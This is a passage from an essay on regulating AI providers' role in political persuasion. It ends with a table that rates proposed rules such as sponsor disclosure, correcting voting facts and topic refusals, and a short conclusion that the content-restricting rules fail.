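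| Limit volume and look for linked accounts through metadata | Passes | The provider does not need to read the conversations |
| Name political sponsors and limit political targeting | Passes only with safeguards | A narrow definition of "political", the same duties for all sides, and protection for people at risk |
| Give full access only to vetted users | Passes only with safeguards | Published criteria and a quick appeal |
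| Check customers' instructions for orders to deceive people about identity | Passes only with safeguards | Reviewers ignore the political message |
| Correct false voting dates, places and procedures | Passes only with safeguards | Official facts about voting only |
| Test for even-handedness | Passes only with safeguards | Public answers, several judges and no fines based on the score |
| Make a model less persuasive about politics | Fails | It restricts arguments because they work |
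| Refuse lawful political topics | Fails | Someone chooses the topics |
| Block lawful political claims as misleading or hateful | Fails | Someone judges the claims |

The sceptic is right about the last three rules. The others would make the concealed operator's false identity unlawful and give a provider a fair chance of noticing him if he used its service. They would not stop an owner who openly used a popular model to argue for lower taxes with true statements. A government could not stop that owner without controlling content.
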